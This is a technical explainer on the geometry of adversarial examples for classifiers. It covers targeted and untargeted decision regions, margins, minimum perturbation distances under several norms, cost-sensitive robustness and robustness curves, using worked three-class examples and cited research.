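B is the nearest wrong label under all three norms, and the smallest perturbation takes the input to (0.5, 0). But the nearest label can depend on the norm. For example, at (0, 1.2), the scores are 0 for A, −1 for B and −0.8 for C. The L2 distance is 0.5 to the surface with B and 0.566 to the surface with C, so B is nearer. The L∞ distance is 0.5 to the surface with B and 0.4 to the surface with C, so C is nearer.

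At the same point, C scores higher than B although B is nearer in L2, so the class with the second-highest score need not be the nearest. Paiton and colleagues point out that some papers use "untargeted" for attacks that aim at the second most likely class. Such an attack can miss a closer wrong label.

The formula doesn't account for limits on the input. If the perturbation it gives would push a pixel above 1, the other pixels must change more to compensate, which increases the distance. For a single flat surface, Hein and Andriushchenko proved that a computer can find the nearest valid point in about the time it takes to sort the inputs.

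### From linear scores to networks

The margin at x is a difference between scores, so it does not by itself give the distance to the boundary. Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the margin by 10 without moving any boundary. With linear scores, the margin is proportional to the distance if the weight difference has the same norm for every pair of classes.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, apply this to the last layer of a deep network. This layer computes linear scores from features, the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the image. The formula therefore gives exact distances between features, but distances between images could be quite different. To compare the two, they used an attack on networks trained to resist perturbations to estimate the L∞ distance from each test image to the boundary. An attack can only overestimate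 this distance. For most of the networks, images with larger margins also tended to have larger estimated distances, with rank correlations of up to 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was weaker for two of the CIFAR-10 networks.

We can also apply the formula to the network's linear approximation at x. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) measure local robustness this way, again taking the minimum over pairwise surfaces. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact on the polyhedral piece that contains x. The nearest boundary point may lie on another piece with different weights, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the distance.

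Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this problem by proving a lower bound. In a smooth non-linear network, the rate at which the gap between two scores shrinks depends on the difference between their gradients, which varies from place to place. Suppose the gap between the scores of y and class k is 1 at x, and the dual norm of the gradient difference is at most 4 within a distance of 0.3. Closing the gap then takes a perturbation of at least 1/4 = 0.25. If the same holds for every other class, no perturbation smaller than 0.25 can change the label. The radius of 0.3 can be replaced by whichever radius gives the strongest guarantee.

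A smaller bound on the gradient difference gives a larger guaranteed distance, so it helps to check the gradients only near x. The local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which used one bound for the entire input space. With linear scores, the gradients are the same everywhere, and the lower bound on the distance becomes the exact formula.

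### Ties and overshoot

The smallest perturbation in the example leads to (0.5, 0), where A and B tie, so whether the attack succeeds there depends on whether a tie counts as a success. Ding and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko, and Fawzi and colleagues (in the 2016 paper) all count it as one. The set of successful points then includes its boundary, and the smallest successful perturbation has size exactly 0.5.

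Paiton and colleagues require another class to score strictly higher than the correct one, which rules out a point where all the scores are equal. Under this rule, a move of 0.5 to the right fails, while 0.51, 0.501 and 0.5001 all succeed, so there is no smallest successful perturbation.

Ngnawé and colleagues define the distance as an infimum, which solves this problem. The infimum is the largest number that is no greater than the norm of any successful perturbation, and here it is 0.5 under either rule. It is also the largest radius within which the label cannot change.

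Ties also affect the definition of the region itself. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, include a point in a decision region only if a single class has the highest score there. Tied points then belong to no region, so the complement of R_y includes them but the union of the other regions does not.

An attack that has to produce a wrong label must go slightly past the tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply DeepFool's final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this makes the perturbation 2% longer than the minimum and moves the input to (0.51, 0), where B scores 0.02 and A scores 0. With linear scores, any overshoot in the same direction, however small, produces a wrong label, because the tied class's score keeps rising relative to y's.

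This guarantee does not extend to non-linear scores. Suppose the input is a single number x, class A always scores 0, and class B scores −x². The two classes tie at x = 0, but B never scores higher than A. Starting from x = 1, the minimum distance to an adversarial example is 1 if a tie counts as a success. If a tie does not count, no adversarial example exists. Such a tie requires an exact coincidence, so it is unlikely to matter much in trained networks.

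Rounding is a more common reason to overshoot. An 8-bit image cannot store a pixel value of exactly 0.5, because that would be 127.5 steps out of 255. If x1 were a pixel in an 8-bit image, the first value past the boundary would be 128/255, or about 0.502.

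## The region and boundary for one chosen label

A targeted attack succeeds only where the classifier outputs the target class t. Its adversarial region is therefore R_t, the set of inputs where Z_t is at least as high as every other score. One number shows how close an input x' is to success:

targeted margin(x') = max over k ≠ t of Z_k(x') − Z_t(x')

The targeted margin is positive where some other class scores higher than t, zero where t ties for the highest score, and negative in the interior of R_t. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, defines a targeted attack as successful when this margin is zero or less. Ties therefore count as successes, so R_t includes its boundary.

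In this formula, the source class y is just one of the classes that t has to beat. For target C in the three-class example, the targeted margin is the larger of 2 − x1 − x2, which is A's lead over C, and x1 − x2 + 1, which is B's lead over C. At the starting point (0, 0), the margin is 2. At (1, 1), C ties with A, but the margin is still 1 because B is ahead of both. At (0, 3), the margin is −1, so the attack has succeeded.

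### A boundary with every neighbour

On the boundary of R_t, t always ties for the highest score with another class, which can be any class whose region borders R_t. On the boundary of the untargeted region, one of the tied classes is always y.

The region of C borders the region of A along one half-line and the region of B along another. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 3), the label changes from A to B at (0.5, 1) and from B to C at (1, 2). At (1, 2), B and C both score 1 while A scores 0, so the attack enters the target region through its border with B, even though the source class is A.

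Some targets have no border with the source class. For example, class D from the previous section, with score 3·x1 − 4, has no border with class A, so an attack from A to D has to enter D's region from B or C.

### How the distances are related

The targeted distance d_t(x) is the norm of the smallest perturbation that takes x into R_t. If no valid input has label t, the distance is infinite. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted ones:

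d_u(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

This holds because any perturbation that produces a wrong label t is also a successful targeted attack for t, so its norm is at least d_t. Therefore d_u is at least the smallest of the targeted distances. Conversely, a successful targeted attack for any label t ≠ y is also a successful untargeted attack, so d_u is at most d_t for every such t. The argument works for every norm, any classifier and any limits on valid inputs, because it only uses the fact that the untargeted region is the union of the regions R_t.

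The other relation concerns the pairwise surface of y and t, where those two classes have equal scores. Call the distance from x to this surface p_t(x). It is only a lower bound on the targeted distance:

p_t(x) ≤ d_t(x)

For continuous scores, this follows from the argument in the previous section. Label y scores higher than t at x but not in R_t, so a straight line from x to R_t meets the pairwise surface before or as it enters R_t.

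The two distances are equal when some nearest point of the surface also belongs to R_t, meaning that no third class scores higher there. This always holds for the target whose pairwise surface is closest to x, because the nearest point of that surface is on the true boundary, as the previous section showed. It may fail for other targets. Comparing all the class scores at the nearest point shows whether it holds. If a third class scores higher there, the distance to the surface is only a lower bound on the distance to R_t.

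The bound can be very loose. A and D have equal scores on the line x1 = 4/3, which is 1.33 from the origin, while the region of D is 3 away. If D's score were 2.01·x1 − 1.1, the line would be 0.55 away and the region 10 away, because D's score would pass A's at a small x1 but grow only slightly faster than B's.

### The nearest point when scores are linear

With affine scores, R_t is a convex polyhedron for the same reason as R_y. It is the set of points x' where (w_k − w_t)·x' ≤ b_t − b_k for every class k ≠ t, and the nearest point must satisfy all these inequalities.

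Chan notes that under the L2 norm this is a quadratic programme, which minimizes a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. Under L1 or L∞ it becomes a linear programme. Standard software solves both, and limits on pixel values only add more linear inequalities. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, describes the L2 solution as the projection of x onto the target region. Because the region is convex, there is exactly one such point if the region is not empty.

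The distance to the untargeted region is easier to compute than the distance to the targeted one. The untargeted region is a union of half-spaces, so its distance comes from one division for each wrong label. The targeted distance has no such formula in general, and finding it requires an optimizer. Chan concludes that targeted attacks are easier to analyze than untargeted ones because R_t is convex and the complement of a decision region is not, but this is true only of the regions' shapes.

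For target C in the example, the inequalities are x1 + x2 ≥ 2 and x2 ≥ x1 + 1. The nearest point of the A–C surface under L2, (1, 1), violates the second inequality and has label B. The nearest point of R_C is the corner (0.5, 1.5), where all three classes score 0. The perturbation (0.5, 1.5) equals 1·(1, 1) + 0.5·(−1, 1), where the two vectors are the directions that raise C's score fastest relative to A's and B's, respectively. Both weights are positive, which is the condition for a corner to be the nearest point under L2.

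| Norm | Distance to the A–C surface | Nearest point of the surface | d_C | Nearest point of R_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | any point from (2, 0) to (0, 2) | 2 | any point from (0, 2) to (0.5, 1.5) |
| L2 | 1.414 | (1, 1) | 1.581 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| L∞ | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) |

The pairwise shortcut underestimates the distance by about 11% under L2 and by a third under L∞, but gives the correct distance under L1. Under L1, all points on one segment of the surface are equally close to the origin, and part of that segment borders the region of C. A program that returned (2, 0) as the nearest point under L1 would still have the wrong label, even though its distance would be correct.

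### Directions that miss the target

With linear scores, an untargeted attack that goes slightly past the nearest boundary point in the same direction is guaranteed to produce a wrong label. A targeted attack has no such guarantee. Chan lists three possible results of overshooting: the input stays in the target class, returns to its original class or enters another one.

The last of these can happen when the target region is narrow. Let the target T always score 0, and let P and Q score 3·x1 − x2 and −3·x1 − x2. T's region is then a thin wedge that opens upwards from (0, 0). For an attack that starts at (−2, −1), in Q's region, the nearest point in T's region is the tip of the wedge. Going 2% too far along that line leads to (0.04, 0.02), where P scores 0.10 and T scores 0, so the label is P. It is safer to reach the boundary and then move towards a point well inside the target region, which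 here means moving straight up.

The same difference affects searches that use a restricted set of directions. Yuan and colleagues attack under the L∞ norm by changing every input by the same amount, up or down, and increasing that amount until the label changes. The three-class example has four such directions from (0, 0), and two of them reach B after a change of 0.5, which equals d_u. None of them ever reaches C, but a perturbation of L∞ norm 1.5 that changes the two inputs by different amounts does. If the scores are linear and the inputs have no limits, one of these directions is always among the best for an untargeted attack, but all of them may fail for a targeted attack.

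Yuan and colleagues measured how often such directions reach a chosen class in real networks. For 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, they picked a random target class and formed a direction by comparing the image with a reference image, keeping only whether each pixel value should rise or fall. They then checked 200 points along the direction. When the reference did not belong to the target class, the direction reached the target 21.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 3.6% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.5% on ImageNet (1,000 classes). When it did, the rates were 38.7%, 11.9% and 10.1%. Most directions missed even when the reference came from the target class, because keeping only the signs discards how much each pixel should change.

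### Labels out of reach

If x1 and x2 are pixel values between 0 and 1, no input gets label C, so d_C is infinite. The best an attacker can do for C is (0.5, 1), where A and B score 0 and C scores −0.5. The A–C surface still touches the unit square at (1, 1), and the pairwise shortcut still gives an L2 distance of 1.414, so a finite pairwise distance doesn't show that an attack is possible.

A perturbation budget can also be too small to reach a particular label. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, call a class reachable from x if a targeted attack can produce it within the distortion limit. Label t is therefore reachable when d_t(x) ≤ ε. From (0, 0), with no limits on the inputs, an L2 budget of 1 makes only B reachable, while a budget of 1.6 makes both B and C reachable. If no wrong label is reachable,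 ε is smaller than d_u and no adversarial example exists within the budget.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing attacks with no limit on distortion. Such an attack should succeed every time, if only by replacing the input with a real example of another class, so one that fails is probably faulty. For a targeted attack, this test assumes that some valid input has label t. This is reasonable for image networks, since a test set usually contains such an image. The distance from x to any such image is an upper limit on d_t.

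### Choosing which label to attack

A targeted distance depends on the target, so a single figure for "targeted attacks" means little until we know how the researcher chose the targets. Carlini and Wagner report three figures:

- Average case: the target is a random incorrect label.
- Best case: they attack every incorrect label and report the easiest.
- Worst case: they attack every incorrect label and report the hardest.

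If the attacks find the true minimum distances, the best case is the minimum of d_t over all targets, which is d_u, and the worst case is the maximum. In the three-class example under L2, the best case is 0.5, the worst is 1.581 and the average is 1.04. An unreachable target makes the worst case and the average infinite, so these figures are only informative together with the share of attacks that succeeded.

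Carlini and Wagner define an incorrect label as one that differs from the image's true label. They point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the best-case distance is therefore zero for the 20% of images it already misclassifies without any perturbation.

ImageNet has too many classes to attack them all, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 random targets out of about 1,000. A sample can miss the easiest and hardest labels, so it can make the best case look harder than it is and the worst case look easier. With 100 of the 999 incorrect labels, it includes the nearest one only about 10% of the time. The sampled best case therefore overestimates d_u for most images, unless many labels are almost equally close.

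### Are untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful"?

Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of their paper because they considered them "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. They saw an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on each target and keeping the closest result. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists this slower procedure as one of the two usual ways to make untargeted examples. The other is to minimize the probability of the correct class.

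This is mostly right as a claim about what an attacker can achieve. A method that can produce any chosen label can also produce some wrong label. The reverse fails once there are three classes, since an untargeted attack from (0, 0) that stops at B does not help an attacker who needs C. With two classes the attacks are identical, so "strictly" does not apply.

But an attack on one fixed target is not more powerful than an untargeted attack. With an L2 budget of 1, an untargeted attack on (0, 0) succeeds and an attack aimed at C fails. The untargeted goal is never harder, and the two goals are equally hard when the target is the nearest label. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called untargeted attacks "strictly easier" in theory. The two phrases are compatible, because an easier goal demands less of the attacker.

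Carlini and colleagues add that, in practice, targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack. Many untargeted algorithms lower the correct class's score, while targeted ones raise another class's score, and an algorithm may get stuck doing one but not the other.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with an example that has one input number and three classes. One wrong class scores higher than the correct class if the input moves far enough to the left. The other wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's as the input moves right, but stays below it within the budget. An untargeted algorithm starts at a random point and moves toward whichever wrong class scores higher there. Half the time it starts on the right, moves further right and fails. With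 two random starts, it succeeds with probability 75%. An algorithm that uses one start to target each wrong class always succeeds.

They also tried a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, the untargeted algorithm found a wrong label in 96.2% of cases where one existed. It succeeded in 92.4% of cases where only one wrong class could overtake the correct one. Their method, MultiTargeted, which attacks each class in turn, succeeded every time. They proved that it always finds the best attack if the scores are linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex and there is at least one start for each wrong class.

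For each class t, however, MultiTargeted maximizes Z_t − Z_y and ignores the other scores, so its runs are not true targeted attacks. With an L∞ budget of 1.2 in the three-class example, the run for C ends at (1.2, 1.2), where A scores 0, C scores 0.4 and B scores 1.4. The label there is B, so the run fails as a targeted attack on C, but MultiTargeted only needs a wrong label. Gowal and colleagues' formula for the number of "confusing" classes also ignores the other scores. It counts every class that can outscore the correct one, although they describe these as classes the classifier can be made to output. It therefore counts C at a budget of 1.2, even though C's region is 1.5 away.

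The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases where the ordinary untargeted algorithm does better. Results on real networks are mixed. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% at a budget of 8/255, the lowest figure on the network's public leaderboard. On the corresponding MNIST network, it lowered accuracy to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned untargeted attack lowered it slightly further, to 88.21%. It is safer to estimate d_u by trying both kinds of attack, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

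### Goals between one label and any label

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) distinguish four attacker goals in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Confidence reduction only makes the classifier less certain. Misclassification makes it assign any wrong label. Targeted misclassification produces some input that the classifier assigns a chosen label, and source/target misclassification makes the classifier assign a chosen label to a specific input.

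Confidence reduction doesn't require crossing a boundary. In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0) lowers the softmax probability of A from 67% to 49%, but the label is still A. Targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification have the same region, R_t, but differ in where the attacker starts. Papernot and colleagues' example of targeted misclassification is an image of noise that a network labels "television". It wasn't made by altering a photograph, so there is no starting point from which to measure a distance. Source/target misclassification starts from an input x, and Papernot and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation, whose norm is d_t(x).

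Fixing the source class as well as the target class restricts which inputs an attack can start from. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may only care about malicious programs that the detector calls benign. The region is still the set of all inputs that the detector labels "benign", but only malicious programs are starting points.

An attacker may also accept several labels. If S is a set of acceptable labels that does not include y, the adversarial region is the union of their decision regions, and the distance is the minimum of d_t over the labels in S. The margin becomes

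max over k not in S of Z_k(x') − max over t in S of Z_t(x')

This is the targeted margin if S contains only t, and the margin from the previous section if S contains every label except y. Both terms need a maximum. One of Chan's slides defines the untargeted region with a minimum over the other scores, which would require every other class to score at least as high as y. In the example, the classifier outputs B at (1, 0), but that rule would not count the point as a success because C scores below A there.

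Adding a label to S can shorten the distance or leave it unchanged. The distance for S is therefore at least d_u and at most the distance for any single label in S. Pairwise surfaces still give a lower bound, but they guarantee the exact distance only when S contains every wrong label, because otherwise a class outside S may have the highest score at the nearest point.

One way to choose S is to ignore mistakes between similar things. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups using WordNet, a database of how words are related. The attack must produce a label from a different group. The same approach can reduce 365 kinds of scene to two groups, 60 private and 305 not private. An attacker who wants to hide that a photograph is private then has 305 acceptable labels.

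Sengupta, Dudley and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of Bounded Misclassification for Operational Security of Deep Neural Networks*, choose the harmful labels by how the wider system will act on them. A military drone may attack a school bus if it mistakes the bus for a tank, but not if it mistakes it for a taxi. They give each pair of labels a similarity from 0 to 1 and treat a mistake as harmless if the similarity reaches a threshold. By their WordNet measure, a golden retriever has a similarity of 0.333 to a Labrador, 0.111 to a cat and 0.0625 to a beer bottle. With a threshold of 0.1, only the beer bottle would be a harmful mistake among these three.

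The measure depends on the application. For digits on a cheque, Sengupta and colleagues rate 1 as close to 2 and far from 9, because reading $100 as $900 costs more than reading it as $200. They do not consider visual resemblance, such as that between 1 and 7, so the most harmful labels may be easy or hard to reach.

They expect a threshold near 1 to force attackers to make larger changes to reach a dissimilar label. But for a fixed classifier, raising the threshold makes more labels harmful, so the distance to the nearest one can shrink but not grow. Any improvement has to come from retraining, and their early results with it were weak. The retrained network was 13.8% accurate on attacked digits, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary one, but many of its mistakes were still outside the permitted similarity.

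### Putting a cost on each mistake

When harmful mistakes are specified only as a set of labels, they all count as equally bad. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, instead use a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to each pair of source and target classes. A cost of zero means the defender doesn't care about that mistake. With a budget ε, the most damage an attacker can do to x is the highest cost among the labels with d_t(x) ≤ ε.

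Suppose that in the three-class example, changing the label from A to B does 1 unit of harm and changing it from A to C does 10. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.5 can do only 1 unit of harm, while a budget of 1.6 is enough to do 10. The pairwise distance of 1.414 would wrongly suggest that a budget of 1.5 is enough to reach C.

Zhang and Evans first trained an MNIST network to resist all mistakes equally, for L∞ perturbations up to 0.2. They then trained other networks to resist only the mistakes that had been assigned a cost. The table shows the share of relevant test images for which they could not rule out a costly mistake.

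| Mistakes with a cost | Trained against all mistakes | Trained against costly mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 read as 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any other digit read as 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% |

Accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed. Another test, inspired by cheque fraud, set the cost of reading a digit as a larger one to the square of the difference, so reading 1 as 9 cost 64. The average cost per image fell from 2.245 to 0.947. The networks were small and the guarantees cover only one small perturbation budget, but the gains suggest that defenders often don't need resistance to every mistake.

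The figures are upper limits on what an attacker could do. Zhang and Evans guarantee that an image cannot become class t by proving that y scores higher than t throughout the budget. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because where t outscores y, a third class may score higher than both. At (0, 0) in the example, with an L∞ budget of 1.2, C can score higher than A, so the guarantee fails, yet no attack within that budget produces C. The average cost adds a further overestimate, because it sums the costs of all the labels that Zhang and Evans could not rule out, although an attack on an image can produce only one label at a time.

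Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended such guarantees to larger networks. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an input many times and outputs the most frequent label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the top label has probability p_top and class t has probability p_t, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

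(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

can make the smoothed classifier output t. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the guaranteed radius is 0.47 against the second class and 0.62 against the third. The radius against any wrong label is the smaller of these, 0.47.

Xin and colleagues prove that the guaranteed radius for a single target label is at least as large as the radius for a set of labels containing it, which is at least as large as the radius for any wrong label. These radii are lower bounds on the targeted, set and untargeted distances, which follow the same order. In three CIFAR-10 tests of an ordinary smoothed classifier, each with a single source class, they guaranteed a radius of 0.5 for 22.3% of images against any wrong label, 33.6% against several labels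 and 50.4% against one.

They also tested their training method on photographs of skin lesions, weighting the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. With this method, 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images had a guaranteed radius of 0.5, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted radii are the same, so this gain came entirely from training the classifier to protect the cost-sensitive images.

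Vadillo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the labels of many altered inputs, taken together, to follow a chosen distribution. This could be the distribution the classifier normally produces, so that a defender who monitors label frequencies notices nothing. For each input, the attack finds the classes reachable within the perturbation budget and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the source class. The distances from the inputs to other classes' regions limit which distributions are possible. If only 20% of the inputs from one class can reach another within the budget, the attacker cannot move more than 20% of them there, whatever probabilities the attack uses.

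## Why the smallest perturbation is the usual objective

Finding an input with a given label is trivial. Any ordinary photograph of a cat is in the "cat" region, and replacing a picture of a dog with it reveals no fault in the classifier. The problem is interesting only when the altered input must stay close to the original, so most definitions use the nearest point in the region.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version of this problem in 2013. Given an image x and a target label l, they look for the perturbation r that

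- minimizes ‖r‖₂
- subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The norm of the solution is the targeted distance d_t(x) for t = l. If several perturbations share the smallest norm, any of them can be used.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posed the untargeted version in the DeepFool paper. They define a classifier's robustness at x as d_u(x), the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which x + r has a different label from x. Their definition does not limit the pixel values of x + r. To measure the robustness of a whole classifier, they divide each image's distance by the image's norm and average the results. DeepFool's estimate for GoogLeNet was 0.0019, so a perturbation of about 0.2% of the image's norm was enough, on average, to change the label.

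### Reasons to keep the change small

A small change is meant to preserve the input's true label, so that a classifier that changes its prediction has made a mistake. This assumption, called truth proximity, can fail within commonly used budgets, but it is most likely to hold for the smallest changes.

A small change may also escape notice. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples are dangerous because people do not recognize them. Airport staff can stop a traveller in an obvious disguise even if it fools the face-recognition system. Escaping notice is a stricter requirement than preserving the label. A stop sign with a bright sticker on it is still a stop sign, but people can easily see the sticker.

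Both aims require only that the perturbation stay within a limit. The smallest perturbation is preferable only because nobody knows exactly what that limit is.

### Reasons to look for the minimum

The stronger reason to minimize is that the minimum is a good measure of robustness. Once we fix the norm and the range of valid inputs, the minimum d_u(x) depends only on the classifier and x, while an attack's success rate also depends on the algorithm and the chosen budget ε. For this reason, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to using attack results as the measure of robustness. A network trained against one attack may resist it and still fail against another.

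The choice of attack can change how much more robust one network appears than another. In the DeepFool experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used three attacks to estimate the average relative distance for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NIN. LeNet appeared 30% more robust than NIN when measured with DeepFool, 63% more robust with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and only 8% more robust with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack behind the panda example. The ratio between the true minimum distances is a single number, and each attack only approximates it.

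Searching for the smallest perturbation also exposes weaknesses that random testing misses. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations designed for one small network had a standard deviation of only 0.063, and that network classified none of the perturbed images correctly.

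### Robust accuracy at every budget

The minimum distances of all the test inputs give the robust accuracy at every ε. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance 0, and any other input survives a budget of ε if its distance is greater than ε. Robust accuracy is therefore

ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with distance greater than ε) / (number of test inputs)

Scionis and colleagues call this function the robustness–perturbation curve. Suppose that five test images have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4.

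| Budget ε | Distances greater than ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 4/5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 3/5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.4 | 2/5 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1/5 |
| 1.4 | none | 0 |

The image with distance exactly 0.5 does not survive at ε = 0.5, because a tie counts as a successful attack. The area under the whole curve equals the average distance, here 0.6, because each image adds 1/5 to the curve's height until ε reaches its distance.

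A second classifier might have distances 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the same images. At ε = 0.5 its robust accuracy is 3/5, compared with 2/5 for the first classifier. At ε = 0.8 its robust accuracy is 0, while the first classifier's is still 2/5. A test at one budget would show only one of these results.

Scionis and colleagues found such crossings in real networks. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, one network had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another had 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and the second network has slightly more area under its curve. Across the L2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

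### Three ways to pose the problem

Let m(δ) be the margin at x + δ, which is positive until the attack succeeds. For a targeted attack, m is the targeted margin. Chan describes three ways to pose the attack as an optimization problem.

| Formulation | Minimize | Subject to | Constant to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | ‖δ‖ | m(δ) ≤ 0 | none |
| Fixed-budget | m(δ) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | ε |
| Penalty | ‖δ‖ + λ·m(δ) | no further condition | λ |

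Chan calls the three forms equivalent and states that the right constants give them the same optimum. This is true of the first two if the scores are continuous and x starts outside the region. Let d be the minimum distance from x to the region, and set the budget ε = d. Every point closer than d is outside the region, so its margin is positive. A point at distance d cannot have a negative margin, because the margin would then reach zero somewhere closer on the straight line from x. The lowest margin within the budget is therefore zero, and the points that attain it are exactly the nearest points of the region.

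But d differs from one input to the next. A fixed-budget attack usually goes past the boundary when its budget is larger than d. In the three-class example, an untargeted attack from (0, 0) with an L2 budget of 1 ends at (1, 0), where B leads A by 1, while the minimum-norm attack stops at (0.5, 0). The fixed-budget result shows only that d is at most 1. If each run were exact, a researcher could find d by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets, and ten runs would narrow the range about a thousandfold.

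A fixed budget is the natural choice when the application sets a real limit, or when only one point on the robustness curve matters. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, uses a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at about ten budgets per network to approximate a curve.

The penalty form is less reliable. If the margin is a convex function of the input, as it is for a targeted attack on linear scores, the nearest point is normally a solution for some λ. For target C in the three-class example under L2, λ ≈ 0.95 gives exactly the corner (0.5, 1.5). Even in the convex case, the nearest point may tie with others. With only classes A and B, moving right from the origin by s gives an objective of s + λ(1 − 2s). At λ = 0.5 the objective is 0.5 for every s, so the penalty does not single out the boundary. At any smaller λ the minimum is at s = 0, and at any larger λ the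 objective keeps falling without limit as s grows.

Without convexity, there may be no suitable λ at all. Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 2, A always scores 0 and B scores x³ − 1. An attack that starts at 0 first succeeds at x = 1, so the minimum distance is 1. The penalty objective is x + λ(1 − x³), which has these values:

- At x = 0, where the attack starts, it is λ.
- At x = 1, the nearest success, it is 1.
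- At x = 2, the far end of the range, it is 2 − 7λ.

If λ is less than 1, the penalized objective is lower at 0 than at 1. If λ is greater than 1/7, it is lower at 2 than at 1. Every λ meets at least one of these conditions, so no penalty constant recovers the minimum-norm perturbation. Squaring the norm does not help, because the objective at 2 is then 4 − 7λ, which is less than its value at 1 whenever λ exceeds 3/7.

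Replacing m(δ) with max(0, m(δ)) solves the problem in this example, because going further past the boundary no longer lowers the objective. Any λ above 1 then gives x = 1. For a ReLU network with a bounded range of inputs, some large enough λ always works, because the margin is linear on each of finitely many pieces and so cannot flatten out as it approaches zero. Curved scores can produce a margin that does flatten out. For example, if A's lead over B were (1 − x)³, the minimizer would fall short of the boundary for every λ.

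Szegedy and colleagues approximated the smallest perturbation by minimizing c·|r| plus the network's loss for the target label and searching over c. They say they searched for the smallest c that succeeds, but c multiplies the perturbation's size, |r|, so the largest successful c gives the smallest perturbation.

They add that the method would be exact for convex losses, but this is not true of every convex loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the target's softmax probability, and it is convex when the scores are linear. For target C in the three-class example, minimizing it with a penalty first reaches C's region at about (0.31, 1.69), which is 1.72 from the origin. The nearest point, at the region's corner, is 1.58 from the origin. The loss depends on all three scores, and the path along which it falls fastest misses that corner.

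### Upper and lower bounds

The norm of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum distance, so an attack that succeeds provides one. A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation up to a certain size succeeds. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recommend using attacks and certificates together to bound a model's robustness from above and below.

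Suppose an attack on the five images above finds distances of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6, and certificates guarantee distances of at least 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. At ε = 0.5, the attack shows that robust accuracy is at most 3/5, and the certificates guarantee that it is at least 2/5. The true value is 2/5, equal to the lower bound.

A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate the robustness claims based on them. One remedy is to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Scionis and colleagues do this and note that more computation can only lower a classifier's measured curve. They suggest rejecting a new classifier early if its curve after a short test is already below that of an established one. This saves time but does not prove that the established classifier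 is better, because that classifier's true curve may also be lower than its measured one.

Because d_u ≤ d_t, a classifier cannot truly be more accurate against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones at the same budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found a paper that reported higher accuracy against untargeted attacks. They call such results "hardness inversion" and treat them as a sign that an attack failed to find perturbations that exist.

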